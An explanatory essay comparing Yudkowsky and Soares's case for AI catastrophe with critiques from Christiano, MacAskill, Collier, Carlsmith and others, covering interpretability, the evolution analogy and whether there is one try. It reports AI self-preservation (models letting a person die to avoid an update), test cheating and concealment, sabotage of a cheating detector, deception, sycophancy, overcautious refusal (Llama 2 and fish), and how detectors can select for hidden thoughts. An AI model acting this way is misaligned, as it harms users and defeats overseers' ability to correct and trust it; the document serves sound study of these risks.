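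Mowshowitz illustrates the point with mathematics. Even if an AI were vastly better at it than Terence Tao, Tao could still tell which of its proofs were right and where it had cheated on a step. But Mowshowitz thinks designing proteins and microscopic machines is different, because the efficient choice there will often be to trust the AI. He finds Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that no combination of checkable outputs could be enough, plausible but unproven.

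A proof is easy to check because a reader can test each step separately. A proposal for aligning a superintelligence would probably contain some mathematics and a lot of argument about how training works, and the argument might make sense only as a whole. We also can't learn much from ordinary research about authors who are cleverer than their reviewers and want them to approve something harmful. Christiano knows this problem well. In a footnote he lists the danger that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise "even if they spent a very long time examining proposed actions", as well as harmful actions whose consequences people would not be able to recognise for many years. His position is consistent, because a research result is easier to check than an action in the world, but his own examples show that some of the cases that matter most fall outside "virtually every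 domain".

An AI might also persuade the people checking it. Mowshowitz is certain that any AI much cleverer than people could get them to do what it wants as long as they read its text. He says it would be unwise to explain why, so readers can't assess his reasons. Christiano thinks an AI with a roughly human balance of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time. If anything, he expects research to come first, because developers would train the AI mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together.

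Mowshowitz generally sympathises with Yudkowsky and Christiano generally criticises him, but on item 20 Mowshowitz is the one who objects. Yudkowsky writes that people who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, and that an AI which perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. Mowshowitz thinks this goes too far. He argues that an AI that told its raters what they wanted to hear would cause bad decisions, as politicians who do the same already do, but that careful users could probably survive it as long as the AI was not scheming to win better ratings later. Christiano includes the copying of human errors in his own list of serious difficulties, and expects it to end in catastrophe once the AI faces unfamiliar situations.

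### Reading the "inscrutable matrices"

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from the numbers inside it, and they might catch a dangerous AI without relying on its outputs. In item 25, Yudkowsky writes that "we've got no idea what's actually going on" inside AI systems, which he calls "giant inscrutable matrices". Christiano accuses him of being unreasonably pessimistic about the subject "while being mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". Christiano agrees that the problem seems hard and that many people are too optimistic about it, and he would have had more sympathy if Yudkowsky had expressed moderate confidence.

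Some evidence already supported Christiano's side in 2022. Mowshowitz had talked to Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and reports that researchers looking inside some networks found that many of the neurons (the network's small computing units) meant something. For example, a neuron might respond to a curve at a certain place in an image.

Researchers now know much more about what individual neurons do. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable, against the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative signals from the same neuron count separately. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November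 2026) also reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

"No idea" is therefore wrong as a description of the field in 2026, and Yudkowsky's general pessimism about what researchers could learn looks less justified than it did. But he wanted to know whether an AI was "planning how to kill us", and a list of what each neuron does won't answer that by itself, because researchers would still have to work out what the neurons are computing together.

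Yudkowsky has two further arguments that don't depend on the matrices staying inscrutable. In item 26 he points out that discovering a murderous plan in one AI does not tell anyone how to build an AI without one. If a cautious developer refused to run the system, a careless one might build another within two years. This argument relies on the two-year figure, which Mowshowitz doubts. It also assumes that the discovery would not change anyone else's behaviour, but clear evidence of a murderous plan might persuade governments to act.

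Item 27 is about training an AI against a detector of harmful thoughts. Suppose a detector flags 90 of an AI's 100 harmful thoughts, and training penalises every flag. The flags would stop if the AI no longer had harmful thoughts or if it learned to have them in a form the detector misses. Mowshowitz accepts this as obvious. Christiano answers that Yudkowsky is attacking only one way of using the tools. Developers could, for instance, keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to run the finished AI. That would help, but a company that scrapped every AI that failed the test and trained new ones until one passed would still be selecting for concealment, though more slowly.

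### What a failed search shows

Yudkowsky treats MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would accept shutdown as a reason to think this approach won't work. Christiano says the failure is "not much evidence", because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.

How much the failure shows depends on how likely MIRI was to succeed if a formula exists. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that one exists, and that MIRI would have missed it nine times out of ten. After the failure, the chance becomes

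0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 percent

which is hardly a change. If MIRI would have missed it only three times out of ten, the same calculation gives 23 percent. Yudkowsky's inference therefore requires a high opinion of MIRI's chances, and he gives no independent reason for one.

Mowshowitz agrees that the problem is extremely hard, but finds some hope in people who care more about preserving a fair procedure than about winning under it. They will argue against their removal from office but leave if the procedure goes against them, and they want their successors to do the same. He admits that people usually stop behaving this way when they expect to die or to suffer something comparably terrible. So humans show that some willingness to accept correction can coexist with general intelligence, but that willingness usually fails at the high stakes that worry Yudkowsky.

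Christiano makes the broader objection that Yudkowsky usually shows only that one version of a research programme fails. To show that the programme is hopeless, Yudkowsky would have to show that no version will work, including versions that later researchers design after learning from mistakes. Christiano also says that Yudkowsky readily assumes a future AI will find some way of causing trouble that nobody has foreseen, but gives future researchers much less credit for finding some way to prevent it.

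However, unknown factors are more likely to hurt alignment than to help it. If a bridge's designer forgets something, the bridge is more likely to collapse than to carry extra traffic. Alignment has a narrow target, so someone who knows little about it should worry more than someone who knows little about, say, the prospects for faster computers. This supports a high estimate of the danger, but not one close to certainty. Yudkowsky has since advised humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before trying again.

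The same dispute comes up over planning. Yudkowsky writes that a world on course to survive would already have had a written, public plan for decades. Christiano doubts that surviving worlds have plans in this sense, and another commenter adds that the Wright brothers flew without a plan that would meet Yudkowsky's standards. When asked for the plan, Christiano conceded that no existing plan would work "with an acceptably high probability" and survive scrutiny. He mentioned only hopes, such as persuading developers to delay for six months to two years if things look risky. He expects even a successful effort to depart from any earlier plan, but he also says that the best possible world would have many good plans, with extensive analysis, and that this one does not.

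### Several routes, and what could block them all

Most of the list explains why particular approaches will fail. Christiano replies that there can be several hopes for alignment, only one of which has to come true. He directs his own research at worlds where almost everything goes badly, but thinks easier worlds contribute a lot to the overall chance of survival.

If there were five approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of working, and their fortunes were unconnected, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. But approaches to alignment may fail together. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that some common obstacle defeats all five. For each still to have a 10 percent chance overall, each must have a one-in-three chance when the obstacle is absent. The chance that at least one works is then

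0.3 × (1 − (2/3)⁵) ≈ 26 percent

Yudkowsky's most general items describe obstacles of this sort. If he is right that good behaviour learned in safe training breaks down in dangerous conditions, many approaches fail at once. One successful approach might not be enough either, because every developer able to build a lethal AI would have to adopt it or be stopped. Still, even with a strong common obstacle, several approaches together offer more hope than any one alone. Yudkowsky can be nearly certain of failure only if he is nearly certain that the obstacle is real.

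Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether developers can rely on AIs to criticise one another. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate with each other against people (items 34 and 35). Christiano replies that developers need not depend on what the AIs want, because they can use gradient descent to select AIs that raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. He admits that he may have misunderstood Yudkowsky. His reply also doesn't rule out an AI that raises such objections in thousands of ordinary cases but withholds them in a critical one, when a correction would come too late.

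Having several routes helps less if there is little time to try them. In the comments, Christiano put the chance of a singularity, an extremely rapid transformation of the world by AI, at about 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. A commenter who expected it sooner agreed with most of his objections but thought a 50 percent chance by 2030 ought to make him considerably more pessimistic. There would be less progress in interpretability, fewer useful warnings and less time for governments to learn. Christiano's case for hope depends partly on when he expects the singularity, though many of his technical objections do not.

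### Others had seen the same difficulties

Yudkowsky claims in item 41 that other people could not have written the list, and takes this as a sign that they are unlikely to contribute much. Christiano answers that more careful arguments about more important difficulties already existed elsewhere. His example is a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows. An AI guarding a warehouse, for instance, might be rewarded when a camera shows that the goods are still there. If the goods were gone, it could still earn the reward by putting a photograph of them in front of the lens. The AI would know that the goods were gone, and its owners would need a way to get that knowledge out of it.

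Christiano counts at least ten difficulties in the report that are as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's 2022 list, and about half of the ten overlap with that list. In one, an AI that understands people well finds it easier to predict what they would say than to report what is true, so it would repeat their mistakes in situations they can't judge. In another, researchers penalise an AI for taking a long time to answer, hoping to encourage honesty, and it responds by finding a second, slower process to do its thinking.

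The report is a good answer to the claim that nobody but Yudkowsky could see the problems. It doesn't make the problems look easier, because Christiano thinks about half of the ten difficulties it raises are not on Yudkowsky's list and are, if anything, more important. A commenter who skimmed the report complained that it had no central list of difficulties. Christiano replied that it dealt with one main problem and introduced the difficulties as obstacles to possible solutions, and he pointed to the footnote where he had since collected ten of them.

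Another researcher had privately written down objections when the 2022 list appeared, and found many of them in Christiano's post. The shared objections included pivotal acts, interpretability and Yudkowsky's habit of moving from "this doesn't obviously work" to "this is doomed". The reply began "Why privately?!" and is evidently from Yudkowsky, since its writer recalls being the first to say openly that everybody was dead. He asked whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did, and urged anyone who thought they had a solution to speak up.

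### Shard theory and who chooses the target

One researcher challenged item 19, where Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to use training to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than its own inputs and rewards. The researcher pointed out that people do care about things in the world, such as their friends and their dogs. The human genome brings this about millions of times a day, the researcher argued, so there must be some mechanism that does it.

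The researcher's account of the mechanism is called shard theory. When something rewarding happens, the brain strengthens the thoughts that seem to have led to it. A child who thinks about a lollipop, gets one and enjoys it comes to value lollipops. Values therefore form around things people already have in mind when the reward arrives. Human ancestors did not think about spreading their genes while eating or courting, so evolution had no way to make them value it. On this theory, AI developers might succeed where evolution failed if they reward an AI for the right things once it can think about them.

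Another commenter replied that nobody chooses what a person will care about, so a child who grows up to love horses or chess is not a designer's failure. AI developers, however, need the AI to care about a particular target. The commenter accepted that people come to value specific things in the outside world, perhaps even predictably, but denied that humans are an example of anyone steering that process towards a goal chosen in advance. The first researcher then put the distinction in those terms, and the two agreed on it.

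After this exchange, item 19 still accurately describes what people knew how to do in 2022, but it is less convincing as a reason for despair, because humans prove that some kind of training can produce concern for the outside world. Mowshowitz reacted similarly. He saw the lack of any known method as a bad sign, but also as something people could overcome.

### What Yudkowsky answered

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Yudkowsky took up the technical objection about imitation. In item 32 he doubts that developers could train a powerful AI purely on human words, because words show only the surface of human thought. Christiano thought progress in language models had made it roughly 50-50 whether imitating human thought would be competitive when AI began to transform the world. Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky had only meant that imitation would not be safe. Yudkowsky confirmed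 this, saying that imitation can produce powerful systems, but that in the limit the result is a system with its own goals that works out how to imitate people.

Christiano replied that the important question is when this happens. If AIs that merely imitate people become superhuman researchers first, they could help with alignment before the danger arrives. Language models at the time solved problems much better when they copied human problem-solving than when they had to solve a problem in order to predict human behaviour. He took this as weak evidence that the dangerous change would come late, and asked Yudkowsky for an argument that it would come early. Another commenter argued that it would, because a full imitation of a human brain would be more complicated than a shrewd agent that could work out what people would do. The commenter couldn't say at what level of ability the change would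 come.

Yudkowsky's replies there do not address the objections about pivotal acts, checking research or his knowledge of interpretability. MIRI's 2025 edition of the list still treats some pivotal use of AI as necessary, but it drops item 41, and with it the claim that nobody else could have written the list.

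## Test the inference from evolution and training to alien goals

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", that an AI trained to be helpful will end up wanting something else. They use examples from current AI and the evolution analogy. Christiano accepts much of their reasoning about training, but calls natural selection "a relatively weak analogy" for AI training in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. The two positions are compatible because people use the analogy to support both a modest conclusion and a drastic one.

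### The steps of the analogy

1. Natural selection had one standard, which was how many copies of their genes people left behind.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, because those wants led to surviving children in the conditions of the time.
3. When people gained new options, they found ways to satisfy the wants without meeting the standard. They use contraception, and they sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides almost no energy.
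4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that it adjusts the inside of a network until the outputs score well, whatever the network ends up wanting.
5. An AI trained to be helpful may therefore acquire wants that merely coincide with helpfulness during training, and may satisfy them in other ways once it has more options.
6. Developers will not find and remove all such wants in time, so alignment will almost surely fail.

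The weak reading of the analogy is only that training does not automatically instil its target, and it stops at step 5. The strong reading continues to step 6. Human history makes step 5 more believable because it provides an example of steps 1 to 3, but it provides none of step 6, since natural selection involved no inspection of people's wants and no attempt to correct them before contraception arrived.

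Yudkowsky and Soares explain step 5 without biology in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, one of the book's online supplements. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or, most likely, a mixture of many such things. Any of these would get the barn painted. A much more capable AI that liked approving looks would behave very differently from one that liked bright colours, but the barn's owner can't tell from the red paint which one they have.

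The supplement also describes an informal poll of more than 1,500 people about how much people care about spreading their genes. In it, a "shady superbeing" offers to give each of a million children one of the respondent's chromosomes for $1. About 51 percent accepted, and only 30 percent would have paid $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. But a child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,478, which makes the refusals even more striking. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll very seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers are an unusual group and some people may have distrusted the superbeing. The poll suggests a partial match between what people want and what selection favoured.

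Contraception is a less clear example than it looks. People limited their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have tended to have fewer than farmers. One critic infers that people evolved a way of weighing how many children to have, and that it still works. The same difficulty doesn't arise with sucralose, or with the fact that men don't queue at sperm banks, where they could have many descendants with little effort.

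### What breeders and developers can do

Christiano's main objection is that people can deliberately shape AI training. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, and that it supports a "much more tentative conclusion". If somebody bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he expects they would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the range of behaviour humans show now. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks the breeding might stop working only at a level far beyond present human abilities. So he rejects step 6 for AIs of moderate ability but does not claim that breeding would work for ever.

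Dogs are the obvious test case. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most recent breeds rarely attack people unprompted, except those bred for aggression. But a critic of the book who uses this example admits that a superintelligent dog might still be a disaster, for instance by replacing humanity with owners who were better at playing with it.

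The philosopher Will MacAskill, who posted a review of the book on X, accepts the weak reading. He thinks evolution is a fine way to give a layperson the gist of AI training but a bad guide to how hard alignment is. He argues that developers will be trying to produce AIs that behave well in unfamiliar conditions, whereas evolution had no goal of producing creatures that would keep maximising the spread of their genes in such conditions. He lists four advantages developers have. They can watch an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can shape an individual mind throughout training instead of choosing among randomly varied genomes. They can look inside it, at least partially, with interpretability tools. And they can train against a general desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

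He also objects to inferring an AI's goals from what most possible goals are like. Most directions a gun could point would miss the target, but that is little evidence that someone who is aiming will miss. Max Harms of MIRI agrees that the number of possible goals proves nothing by itself. He thinks the argument also requires the claim that present training pushes only weakly towards the goals developers want.

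Testing gives developers a lot of information about ordinary situations. Suppose testers draw 3,000 situations at random from those an AI will meet, and it behaves well in all of them. If it really misbehaved once in every thousand, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

so they could be fairly confident that its failure rate was lower than that. They would have learned much less about any situation they could not include, and the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most is one in which the AI could actually take over. A defender of the analogy points out that nobody could usefully test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the person wouldn't believe the test. The same defender thinks evolution is a better comparison than breeding for this reason. Humans went from a life with few options to one with many, and a dog never does.

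Harms grants that careful training could make an AI somewhat robust to new conditions, but he doubts that companies will be careful enough. He would want them to test each AI on strange new problems with checkable answers and start over if it failed. His worry about companies is reasonable, but it is a different argument from the evolution analogy, and it would be weaker if a company adopted this procedure.

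### What chapter 4 uses the analogy for

Jeremy Gillen, who defends the book, thinks MacAskill misstates its fourth chapter. On Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that training shapes preferences in complicated and poorly understood ways. They then add that some of the complications are hard to spot, some are hard to fix, and some will appear only after an AI has reflected on what it wants or after AIs have built other AIs. They write that if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions, their claim would be only that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

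That quotation supports Gillen. The authors evidently didn't think evolution was enough to establish the strong conclusion. Another reader objected that very few people would read the chapter as making such a narrow point, and that the authors never carefully discuss what happens when developers examine a half-trained AI and adjust it. Gillen doesn't remember such a discussion either, but thinks a general audience doesn't need one.

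However, Gillen's defence makes the analogy less important. If evolution shows only that training has complicated results, the strong conclusion depends on how hard the complications are to spot and repair, and evolution is no guide to that. By Gillen's own account, the chapter uses examples to argue briefly that they are hard to spot, but doesn't support the claim that they are hard to repair. MacAskill's four advantages are all ways of spotting or repairing complications, so they bear on the part of the argument that most needs support, even if he was wrong about which part the authors relied on most.

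### Genomes, weights and childhood

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more technical objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. They compare selection to training a program that then trains a network, in which case it would be unsurprising if the network had quirks that nobody could predict from the program's objective.

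Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, takes up about a thousand times as much data as the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so stores two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The model has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

On pages 64 and 65 of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how gradient descent differs from natural selection, and *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the subject among the questions the chapter covers. In the supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the difference makes human-like values less likely. In their account, early humans did better if they looked like good friends, but a small genome could not hold complete instructions for faking friendship. Genes that made people into real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient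 descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so that shortcut is less necessary. They add that most evolved animals lack human values too, and give the example of lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects AIs to become kind because people did, but Barnett and colleagues are making a claim about control. Suppose one version of a network is always honest and another is honest only when somebody could check. If somebody could check every answer in training, both versions would score the same, so gradient descent would not favor either, however many weights it can adjust. If developers then find a test that distinguishes the two, they can correct the network directly, while a breeder would have to wait for a useful mutation. This fine control is therefore valuable, but only for correcting differences that tests can detect.

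Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better comparison for gradient descent than evolution is, because learning also changes the network that produces behaviour. A person who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so "You do get what you train for." The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because medieval merchants in societies that condemned usury devised contracts to disguise interest, and because children have inherited drives that an AI may lack. On the other hand, developers choose what to reward, while parents cannot choose what a child's brain finds rewarding, which sometimes includes cruelty or cheating. In this respect developers are more like breeders than parents. Evolution, human learning and breeding are all comparisons that don't fit very well.

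Quintin Pope had earlier criticised a different use of evolution, the argument that AI abilities will suddenly shoot up because human abilities did. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that for most of evolutionary history nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Human culture then let each generation keep what the last had learned, which quickly tapped an enormous reserve of learning. Pope sees no similar reserve, roughly a billionfold, waiting to be tapped in AI. If he is right, the history of human intelligence gives little reason to expect a fast takeoff. Training could still give AIs the wrong wants, so his critique does not affect step 5.

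### The argument without evolution

In a reply to MacAskill, Rob Bensinger of MIRI restates the case without appealing to evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that together happen to lead to success in training. He says current AIs show signs of this, with conflicting and often very strange drives, even though companies try hard to make them normal. He adds that the companies' repairs hide the problem without fixing its causes. For example, researchers painstakingly get a model to follow its rules, but it stops following them when users switch to Portuguese.

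This is a better argument than the analogy because people can check it against existing AIs. It also addresses repairs, the subject Gillen found unsupported in chapter 4. If Bensinger is right about repairs, a developer who sees bad behaviour disappear learns little about whether it will return under different conditions.

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that OpenAI's models became dramatically better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and patched them. They are right that patching has worked for ordinary use, and Bensinger does not deny it. But he doubts that the patches would hold in an AI that can find options its makers never considered. Fewer user complaints can't settle that, though it would be odd to count only the failed patches as evidence about the future.

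### Human faults or alien ones

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the drives behind current AIs are alien. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they offer six kinds of evidence:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose to let a person die or otherwise kill them to avoid an update.
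- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated in places that were harder to spot.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots encouraged delusions in vulnerable users, in some cases alongside psychosis or suicide.

They also list AI behavior that is simply odd. Two chatbots left talking to each other can drift into gibberish, and a Claude model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled players into a small box to "protect" them.

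Collier replies that the most capable models learn from human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and that their motives so far "haven't exactly been alien". Flattery, for example, keeps users engaged, which is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an alien growth is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up the journalist Kevin Roose's marriage, but jealousy is a very human motive. Collier adds that overt hostility like Sydney's had become very rare by 2025. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should have mentioned that fixes exist, though she agrees that these may not work on much more capable AIs.

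Barnett and colleagues describe each of the six kinds of evidence as human, noting that Hitler was a real person. They think the list therefore supports a theory of "human drives" better than the theory it was meant to support.

They are right about the content of the behaviour, but familiar behaviour can have an unfamiliar cause. An actor who plays a jealous lover need not be jealous. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a chatbot plays whatever character fits the text in front of it, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its rules) may change the character but not the drive to play characters. If so, "MechaHitler" is mainly evidence about the character. But in the same supplement they guess that in mid-2025 it did not quite make sense to speak of the "preferences" of AIs at all, because the AIs were only just beginning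 to behave as if they wanted things. Someone who believes that shouldn't treat those AIs' faults as strong evidence of strange preferences.

Human faults would not be reassuring in a superintelligence anyway. Barnett and colleagues argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans smarter, they should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. That might follow for an AI that resembled a decent person, but not for one that resembled Sydney, let alone Hitler.

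The strongest evidence in the authors' favour may be that ChatGPT can say nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions and then encourage them. Collier's commercial account explains why a company's training might reward such behaviour, but the company did not intend it and the model can describe the harm. So knowing what people consider good has not been enough to make a model act on it. Step 5 would lead one to expect this failure, but the failure doesn't require anything alien.

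Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes a position between the two camps. He wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic and after long discussions of the issues with Soares. Like the proponent of shard theory, he thinks evolution could not make early humans want something they had no concept of. AIs, however, learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that those concepts will shape what they want. The AI misbehaviour that he knew of mostly served goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task or staying switched on. He had not yet seen an AI go badly wrong while pursuing a very strange goal, but warned that this could change fast.

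Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment learn from incidents like Sydney but not from how rare they are. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by saying that friendly talk is weak evidence of friendliness, because companies trained the models until they talked that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, and call such reasoning unfalsifiable. But nobody trained the coworker by rewarding generosity and penalising every lapse. If a sincere AI and a role-playing AI would both pass the training, we can't tell them apart by whether they pass. Good behaviour in situations unlike the training is better evidence, and Carlsmith thinks current models behave fairly well in such situations.

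He still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would look strange if people understood them, and some of their private reasoning that researchers have published seems to him the product of a "strange, alien mind". But he doubts that strange motives are enough to cause disaster.

### Two experiments on narrow training

Researchers can study step 5 directly by training a model on one narrow task and seeing what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exchanges whose answers contained undisclosed security holes that the user had not requested. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including praise for Nazis and proposals that AIs should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training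 on the same sort of code did not have this effect when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

The experiment strongly supports the weak reading, because training targeted only the model's code but also changed its apparent attitude to humanity. The experiment also supports Collier's view that the faults resemble human ones. The effect depended on whether the code betrayed the user or did them a favour, and after learning to betray a user, the model behaved like a recognisably human villain.

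In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "a positive update, albeit a minor one". If bad habits come as a bundle, good ones may too, and developers who train for one virtue could get several. They expect this to make weaker AIs more useful than they had thought, but they doubt it will help with superintelligence, because the model's idea of goodness is probably only an approximation and because having the idea is not the same as being driven by it. They cite models that put so much weight on seeming good that they refuse harmless requests, such as Llama 2, which declined on ethical grounds to give the best way to gut a fish.

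That example shows that a model's concept of goodness can be wrong in edge cases. It doesn't show how wrong the concept would be in a better model, or that the errors would be lethal. The experiment therefore gives the strong reading little support, and the bundling of good habits counts slightly against it.

A second experiment was closer to ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. As they expected, it learned to cheat. At about the same point, it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with fictional criminals. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

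The researchers then tried to repair the model. Ordinary training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave on more complex tasks. This is almost exactly the superficial fix Bensinger describes, and it is the best support here for his argument. Another remedy worked much better. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour never appeared. They were able to find this remedy because they already knew what was wrong with the model.

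### What the strong reading still needs

If the weak reading alone is sound, developers can't infer from an AI's good behaviour in training that it wants what they want, and they have a reason to check it for unwanted drives before giving it more power. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that developers will miss some of these drives or fail to correct them, and that the remaining drives will lead the AI to take over.

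Carlsmith disputes the claim that the remaining drives will lead to a takeover. He accepts for argument's sake that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse chances to seize power, and should avoid giving them long-term goals of their own. Such an AI could have odd motives and still be safe if it reliably turned down those chances. He compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough for practical use even though tiny changes people wouldn't notice can fool it.

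Carlsmith recognises that the comparison with a classifier is limited, because people can correct a classifier after it mislabels a cat, and strange motives make it harder to predict which situation will produce the first serious failure. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people, and wants any period of reliance to be short. Harms has moved some way towards Carlsmith's view. He used to think that any AI with a real chance to take over and even slightly wrong goals would cause a catastrophe. After reading MacAskill, he decided that an AI close enough to full corrigibility might not, though he doubts that companies will produce one without far more care and restraint.

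Bensinger answers that an AI's options keep growing as it improves itself and gains influence. He argues that safeguards that make its goals robust in some respects will then fail in others, so a small flaw will eventually matter. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, with help from increasingly capable AIs, will be insufficient. Neither evolution nor the experiments can justify that confidence. Humans did drift away from what natural selection favoured, but nobody was watching them for signs of it. The Anthropic researchers found one repair that failed and another that mostly worked.

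## Test whether there is only one try

The Anthropic researchers could try a second repair because nobody had died when the first one failed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that with superintelligence, humanity "only gets one shot at the real test," and in 2022 Yudkowsky traced almost all of the danger to this first critical try.

### What people can learn beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts the first, that people have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI able to kill them. He rejects the second, that experiments and failures before then can teach them nothing about alignment.

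Space missions show how the first can be true and the second false. In his review of the book, Steven Adler points out that engineers can only approximate Martian conditions before a spacecraft reaches Mars, and that the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its makers did not anticipate. They had one attempt at that landing, but their tests on Earth were still worth doing. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms of MIRI gives the example of an asteroid spotted too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. People would have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft, but they would still have only one shot because a miss would kill everyone, however closely the task resembled earlier ones.

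Yudkowsky comes close to the second claim in item 13 of the 2022 list, where he guesses that about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have started to deceive their developers. He does not make the claim outright, since he grants in item 3 that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. He argues that failing to solve it would kill them regardless of any other problems, while solving it would let them study the remaining problems in AIs that no longer hide them. This is a good answer to the idea that hidden problems will accumulate where no one can study them, but it requires researchers to know when they have solved deception, and an AI that deceived them well enough would appear honest.

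Christiano thinks having only one try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. Researchers can make progress in the ordinary way, by studying small models that already exhibit alignment failures and working toward interpretability standards they can't yet meet. But nothing forces a company to meet those standards before it builds something lethal. He thinks people might find a solution and die anyway because a company went ahead without it.

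### Whether there will be a critical try at all

Collier writes in her review that if AI progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms replies that she is counting tries at a different problem, because if a weaker AI attempted a takeover and failed, its developers might learn something useful but would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

In the discussion under Harms's essay, Collier accuses him of assuming what he needs to show. An AI defined as able to take over the world can do so, but she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could. Takeover involves problems that intelligence alone may not solve. The biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could do the kind of bioengineering in the book without many slow, real-world experiments. She expects AIs to spend a long time more capable than human experts but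 unable to defeat humanity alone, and thinks the outcome will depend on how people and other AIs respond during that time.

Another critic of Harms's essay goes further and denies that there will ever be a single "it" to align. He compares AI to genetic enhancement. If each generation of enhanced humans were slightly more capable than the last, they would gradually come to run companies and governments, and nobody could name the moment when "the superhuman" arrived. Successive AI systems might likewise take over a growing share of the world's work, with developers correcting the faults of each release in the next.

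Others answered that people could lose the ability to change course long before anything looked like a takeover. One noted that much of the stock market's value now depended on AI investment, which had not been true five years earlier, and that people already cited this as a reason not to stop. Another pointed out that well-aligned systems would have to outcompete badly aligned ones after both had become too capable for humans to correct.

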